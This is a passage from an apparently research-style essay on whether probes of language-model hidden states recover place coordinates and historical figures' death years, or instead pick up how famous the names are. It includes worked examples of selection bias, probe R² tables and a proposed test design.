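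Feuerstein and colleagues tested newer models that turn a text into a single vector, including Google's text-embedding-004. They chose two pairs of places at opposite ends of the map, added up the vector differences between the places in each pair, and ranked other places by their cosine with the sum. Among selected well-known places, the scores correlated with latitude at .80 and with longitude at .94. These places were chosen mainly by page views and World Heritage status, so their fame probably varies less than on the full list and can't easily explain the high correlation for longitude. But an axis built from only two pairs can also reflect other differences between the places in them, including fame.

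A second test used the places with more than 2.5 million page views. Correlations with the order of longitude ranged from .70 to .93 in three parts of the globe. In this test the researchers gave the model the country as well as the city, as in "Manhattan, United States", which makes the task much easier. They don't report how accuracy varies with page views in either test.

Recent work on current chatbots and open models mostly addresses other questions. *GPSBench* (2026) scores models' answers instead of probing their hidden states. All the models did well at naming countries, but their accuracy for cities was below 25%. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) does probe hidden states, including those of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS, for positions within cities such as Los Angeles. But it trains the models with location in the input, so its probes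 measure how well a model organises the locations it is given, and the fame of a place's name has little effect on the result.

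## Death years of historical figures and the effect of fame

Fame is harder to separate from date than from longitude, because more people are recorded from recent periods and writers pay more attention to the recent past. Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes on Llama-2's hidden states to predict the death years of 37,539 historical figures, including Cleopatra, Dante and Carl Sagan. The probes did well, but no published study seems to have measured how much of their success fame could explain.

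### How fame and era become related

*A cross-verified database of notable people, 3500BC-2018AD* (Laouenan, Bhargava and colleagues, 2022) combines Wikidata with seven language editions of Wikipedia to list 2.29 million people. The listed people alive at any given time made up about 1 in 250,000 of the world's population in antiquity and 1 in 3,000 in 1950.

If the true share of notable people never changed, this difference would measure forgetting. On that assumption, Laouenan and colleagues estimate that 15.2% of notable people drop out of the record each century, or 56% after 500 years and 81% after 1,000. The assumption is doubtful because Jara-Figueroa, Yu and Hidalgo (2016), in *Human Collective Memory from Biographical Data*, found that the number of memorable biographies per head changed sharply when printing arrived and again when newspapers and journals matured. Many people missing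 from earlier periods may never have had much written about them.

Someone from antiquity usually had to be exceptional to have an entry today, but the bar is lower for recent people. In *Pantheon 1.0, a manually verified dataset of globally famous biographies*, Yu, Ronen and colleagues (2015) kept only the 11,341 people with articles in more than 25 languages, about 1% of those they found in Wikipedia, yet over 1,000 of them are soccer players.

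Recent people also get more attention than their lasting importance would predict. Yu and colleagues note that Wikipedia's contributors favour contemporary people and events. Deaths add a short-lived boost. *Postmortem memory of public figures in news and social media* (2021) followed mentions of 2,362 public figures for 400 days after they died, and describes the average number of mentions on day t as

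S(t) = a·t^(−b) + c

The first term is a burst that fades quickly, and c is a constant baseline that people seem to build up during their lives. The burst fell below the baseline after 14 days in the news and 18 days on Twitter, and it made up only a quarter of all mentions after 31 days in the news and 36 on Twitter. It affects a timeline only for people who died while journalists were writing the texts in the corpus, not for those who died a century earlier.

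Some measures of fame are calculated partly from a person's birth date. The Historical Popularity Index in the Pantheon dataset adds up several logarithms, including those of non-English page views and of the number of years since birth. Someone born in 500 BC gets 2.2 points more for age than someone born in 1900, the same increase as from nine times the page views. People under 70 also lose a point for every seven years below that age, so a 30-year-old loses 5.7 points, equivalent to a 300-fold drop in page views. Yu and colleagues designed the index this way to offset the bias towards recent people. But using it to control for fame in a timeline would also remove some of the date information, and a salience-only baseline that used it would already contain some of that information.

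### How a page-view threshold creates a correlation

Selecting people by fame can link fame to date even where the two were unrelated. Suppose 1,000 ancient and 1,000 modern figures have the same distribution of lasting renown. Each person's score is the base-10 logarithm of their monthly page views, which equals their renown, plus 1 if they are modern.

| Renown | People in each group | Score if ancient | Score if modern |
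|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 300 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 90 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 10 | 4 | 5 |

A researcher now keeps only the figures with at least 1,000 views a month, a score of 3. Ancient figures need a renown of 3 to reach that score, but modern ones need only 2, so 100 ancient and 400 modern figures remain.

| | All 2,000 figures | The 500 above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Average renown, ancient | 1.51 | 3.10 |
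| Average renown, modern | 1.51 | 2.28 |
| Correlation of renown with being modern | .00 | −.58 |
| Correlation of score with being modern | .58 | .15 |

The threshold removes most of the correlation between page views and era, but creates an equally strong one between renown and era. If a model's hidden states reflect lasting renown, a probe trained on the 500 remaining figures could use renown to distinguish ancient people from modern ones, which would fail on the full pool.

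Controlling for page views would make this worse. Among the remaining figures with a score of 3, every ancient one has a renown of 3 and every modern one a renown of 2, so renown identifies the era perfectly. Real data are noisier, but a study that matches people on page views should also check a measure of more lasting fame.

### A quota of 350 people per decade

Gurnee and Tegmark kept the 350 most famous historical figures who died in each decade, ranked by the index numbers of their Wikidata entries. Editors tended to create entries for well-known people first, so a low number is a rough sign of fame. For places, they had used a page-view threshold instead.

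In the invented example, a quota of 100 people per era would keep everyone with a renown of 3 or 4 in both groups. Renown would then be unrelated to era, but page views would still correlate with era at .86 because modern figures would keep their bonus. If the modern pool were ten times as large, with the same proportions at each level, all 100 modern places would go to people with a renown of 4. Renown would then be higher among modern figures, the opposite of what the threshold produced.

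The real pool is much larger for recent centuries. Barenholtz divides the figures whose names GloVe covers into five periods with roughly equal numbers of people. The period from 1600 to 1814 has 7,456 people, or about 347 per decade, so nearly every decade reached its quota. The period from 935 BC to AD 1150 has 6,861, or about 33 per decade, so the researchers must have kept everyone their source listed for most of those decades.

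Recent figures therefore had to be among the most prominent of a large group, while early ones only had to appear in the source. This would make fame increase with date. But many obscure people from early periods never made it into the source, which would make fame decrease with date. Neither the paper nor its appendix reports how fame varies with death year in the final list, so it is unknown whether the correlation is positive or negative.

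### How well probes predict death years

The next table gives R² for year of death. The first column covers all held-out figures, but each set of static vectors is scored only on the names it includes. The other two columns cover the 4,707 held-out figures that have a Wikipedia2Vec entity vector.

| Vectors or model | All figures | With an entity vector | Median error in years |
|---|---|---|---|
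| Word2vec | .42 | – | – |
| GloVe | .50 | .54 | 175 |
| fastText | .57 | .62 | 160 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, averaged words | – | .65 | 150 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity vectors | – | .80 | 109 |
| Pythia-2.8B | .70 | .74 | 124 |
| Llama-2-7B | .79 | .82 | 84 |
| Llama-2-13B | .80 | – | – |
| Llama-2-70B | .84 | – | – |

The entity vectors do about as well as Llama-2-7B, with a difference in R² of .01 before rounding (95% interval from −.04 to .05). Barenholtz concludes that ordinary word associations are enough to produce most of the probe's success once it is clear whom a name refers to.

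This comparison doesn't rule out fame as a confound, because both representations could contain information about it. An averaged word vector mainly reflects how common the words in a name are, while an entity vector may reflect how prominent the person is. Part of the improvement from .65 to .80 could come from better information about fame. More of it probably comes from distinguishing people who share a name, since thousands of people are called Henry or John.

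The scores are less impressive next to simple groupings. Predicting death years only from whether someone died before 500, between 500 and 1400, or after 1400 would give an R² of .80, and predicting them from the century would give an R² of 1.00 after rounding. None of the representations orders people well within centuries, where the correlation between predicted and true death years is .12 for Llama-2-7B and .14 for the entity vectors. When Barenholtz removed all linear information about the century from Llama-2-7B's hidden states, R² fell from .78 to .00, although this removed less than 4% of their variance.

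Differences in fame between centuries matter for these scores, but variation among people who died in the same century does not. Removing the century also removes any difference in average fame between centuries, so this result can't show whether the probe was using the century or fame.

### People with and without an entity vector

Only 63% of the figures have an entity vector, and these figures are probably better known on average than the rest. Every representation scores higher on them. For Llama-2-7B, R² is .82 for figures with an entity vector and .68 for those without.

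That looks like a large effect of fame on accuracy, but the people without an entity vector also died over a narrower range of years. The standard deviation is 396 years for them and 482 for the others. A narrower range lowers R² even if the errors stay the same size. Llama-2-7B leaves 18% of the variance unexplained in the first group. With errors of the same size in the second, the unexplained share would be

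.18 × 482² / 396² = .27

and R² would be .73.

This overstates the effect of the range, especially for weak probes. A linear probe's pull towards the average causes larger errors for people far from it, and a narrower range has fewer such people. If each extra year in the true date moves the prediction by R² years on average, and the remaining scatter stays the same, the expected score is

new R² = 1 − (1 − R²) · [(1 − R²) + R² · 482² / 396²]

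For Llama-2-7B this gives .75. The table applies both calculations, assuming that the two groups have the same average death year.

| Vectors or model | With an entity vector | Expected without, same errors | Expected without, allowing for the pull | Actual without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | .53 | .30 | .41 | .40 |
| fastText | .61 | .42 | .50 | .47 |
| Pythia-2.8B | .73 | .60 | .64 | .60 |
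| Llama-2-7B | .82 | .73 | .75 | .68 |

The narrower range explains between half and two thirds of the drop for Llama-2-7B, and nearly all of it for GloVe. Barenholtz says that part of the difference is mechanical, and from these figures that appears to be the larger part. A drop of .05 to .07 remains for Llama-2-7B, so fame may moderate its accuracy, but much less than it appears to from the raw scores.

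### How much fame could explain

Without a measured correlation between fame and death year, one can only ask how strong it would have to be to explain the results. The correlation of −.58 in the invented example would give a fame-only baseline an R² of .33. Llama-2-7B's R² of .79 is far higher, and the lower limit from the newspaper case would put its partial correlation with death year, controlling for fame, at about .82 or more. GloVe's R² of .50 is less secure, since its partial correlation could be as low as .49.

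Fame would have to correlate with death year at nearly .9 to account for all of Llama-2-7B's score. This seems unlikely, because people who died in the same century vary widely in fame. A curved relation, in which people from the middle of the timeline are the most famous, would help a linear probe even less. Gurnee and Tegmark also tried small neural networks, which could use curved patterns in the hidden states, but the networks raised R² by at most .014 and lowered it slightly for the smallest model.

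Their tests on omitted groups are less informative here than they were for places. When they left a whole century out of the training data, the error for people from that century barely changed, rising from .115 to .119 for the largest model (guessing gives .5). A probe could pass this test by using fame, if fame changed steadily over time, or by using gradual changes in vocabulary.

Barenholtz left out longer periods. The median error for Llama-2-7B was 97 to 133 years for the three middle periods, compared with 101 for a random split of all the figures. It was much larger for the two periods at the ends of the timeline, at 509 years for people who died before 1151 and 337 for those who died after 1814. If fame rose or fell steadily through history and the probe relied on it, the pattern should have continued at least roughly into the omitted periods. The large errors therefore count somewhat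 against such a probe, but not against one that uses fame in a more complicated way. The quota may well have also given the earliest period a different relation between fame and date.

Word vectors for names also contain many other cues to era. An early version of Barenholtz's study used 194 famous people from Homer to Stephen Hawking. The names of people born earlier had vectors closer to "ancient", "greek" and "mythology", while those of people born later were closer to "industrial" and "revolution". Subtracting each name's cosine with "ancient" from its cosine with "modern" gave a score that correlated with birth year at .63. The weights were not fitted by regression, and all 194 people are well known, so fame is unlikely to explain much of the correlation, although "ancient" and "modern" may differ in frequency.

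Occupation could also help predict death years. In the database of Laouenan and colleagues, religious and military figures are prominent until the early 15th century, while sport becomes the largest category after 1950. A vector that encodes whether someone was a bishop or a footballer therefore narrows down the date.

### Timelines of artworks, headlines and speeches

Page-view thresholds are a more direct concern for another of Gurnee and Tegmark's timelines. It contains 31,321 songs, films and books released from 1950 to 2020, all with at least 5,000 page views over three years. A new song may get that many views from current attention alone, without the lasting popularity an old one needs. The R² for release dates was .79 to .89, depending on model size. Gurnee and Tegmark reported no control for popularity with these scores either.

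When the researchers left out one type of work at a time, the error for the largest model rose from .16 to .27. They note that the probe still ranked works in roughly the right order, and suggest that its predictions shifted because the types are unevenly spread over time. Types of work also differ in popularity, so the test doesn't show whether popularity contributed to the shift.

Their third timeline, of New York Times headlines from 2010 to 2020, is less exposed to this problem because the headlines were not selected by page views. The people and events they mention may still differ in fame. The probes reached an R² of .56 to .75 even so.

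Feuerstein and colleagues ordered whole documents instead of names. They applied the same method as for places to State of the Union addresses from 1988 to 2019, with an axis running from early speeches to late ones. The embedding model voyage-lite-01 gave the best results, with a Kendall's τ of .79, which means that about 90% of pairs of speeches were in the right order. For Republican presidents alone, τ was .87. The speeches are all annual addresses by a sitting president, so differences in fame are unlikely to explain these results.

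A second test used the average vector of each day's world news from May 2020 to October 2025. A control axis built from randomly chosen days, without regard to their order, gave much weaker correlations than one built from the same kind of days in the right order. This shows that the correlations are not an accident of having many dimensions, but they could still come from a cue that changes over time, such as fame.

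In additional experiments, Feuerstein and colleagues came closer to controlling for fame by masking years, events and people's names in the texts, which removes many of the words whose prominence could reveal the date. They could still recover the chronological order, though they call the results preliminary. Their axes worked for dates between those used to build them but not for dates outside that range, which they attribute to changing topics rather than a general representation of time.

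### Testing a timeline probe for fame

The data for a proper test already exist. Laouenan and colleagues have released death dates, average page views for 2015 to 2018, the number of language editions and the total length of each person's biographies. Their entries include Wikidata identifiers, so a researcher could match many of them to the people in the Llama-2 study. The separate measures of fame are safer than the combined notability index, which they say tends to favour people born recently.

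A test could proceed as follows:

1. Predict death year from the logarithms of page views, language editions and biography length, using both linear and nonlinear regressions. The best R² on held-out people is the fame-only baseline.
2. Sort the people in each century into narrow bands of log page views, and draw the same number from a given band in every century. Fit a new probe to this sample and report the standard deviation of death years alongside R², in case the range has changed.
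3. Repeat the matching with language editions or biography length, because equal page views can hide differences in lasting renown.
4. Using only the training figures, regress each number in the hidden states on the fame measures and their squares. Subtract the predictions from both training and held-out figures, then fit a new probe.
5. Repeat the subtraction with the fame measures shuffled among people, and again with random directions that hold the same share of variance.

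Matching will be hardest for the earliest centuries, which have few people in each fame band. Combining those centuries would keep more people in the sample but would leave differences in fame within the combined period.

If the fame-only baseline were low and the probe kept its score after steps 2 to 4, fame could explain little of the timeline. A high baseline would not by itself show that the probe relies on fame, because the probe might be using other cues that correlate with fame. A large drop after residualization would also be hard to interpret, because part of the relation between fame and date reflects real history, such as the spread of printing, and residualization would remove that part too.

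### How people date events

People seem to use a similar cue when they judge how long ago something happened. Brown, Rips and Shevell (1982), in *Temporal Judgments About Natural Events*, call it the accessibility principle: the more someone can remember about an event, the more recent it seems. They published a fuller study in 1985.

In their first experiment, 15 students rated how recent 38 events from the 1970s and 1980 were, on a scale from 0 to 9. The events formed 19 pairs matched for content and approximate date, and two judges considered one event in each pair more memorable than the other. The more memorable events averaged 5.7 and the others 5.1, even though the more memorable ones had happened slightly earlier on average. For example, a plane crash in Chicago in May 1979 scored 7.1, while a crash of the same type of plane in Antarctica six months later scored 5.5.

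The effect did not hold for every pair of events. The students judged the assassination of Lord Mountbatten less recent than that of an American ambassador, although Mountbatten's was more memorable and happened later. The average difference was significant across students and across pairs of events, but not in a stricter test that allowed for variation in both at once.

For the second experiment, Brown and colleagues chose 40 news stories from January 4 to 11, 1982. Some students wrote down everything they could remember about each story, and others rated how recent it was. The researchers tested separate groups at three intervals.

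| Time since the last event | Correlation of judged recency with facts recalled | With true date |
|---|---|---|
| Within a week | .80 | .18 |
| 15 days | .69 | .41 |
| 60 days | .68 | .34 |

Judged recency correlated much more strongly with the number of facts recalled than with the true date. But the range of dates was again narrow. All 40 stories came from the same eight days, so a high correlation with the true date was unlikely. The comparison would probably differ for events spread over decades, and differ greatly for people who died centuries apart.

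Later research complicates the principle. Zauberman, Diehl and Bhargave (2010) found in *1995 Feels So Close Yet So Far* that an event feels more distant if it led to many later events, regardless of how memorable it is. Famous events often have many consequences, so fame could make an event seem either closer or further away. In studies by Neusar and colleagues, people thought aloud while dating events, and they dated important recent events more accurately, so importance moderated their accuracy instead of misleading them.

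A researcher could use similar matched pairs to test language models, by comparing the death years that a probe predicts for historical figures who died in the same year but differ in fame. If the probe uses fame as a sign of recency, it will tend to place the more famous person later in every century. If fame only improves accuracy, the order will depend on the era. A linear probe's predictions for obscure people are closer to the average date, so it will tend to place the more famous person earlier in ancient pairs and later in modern ones.
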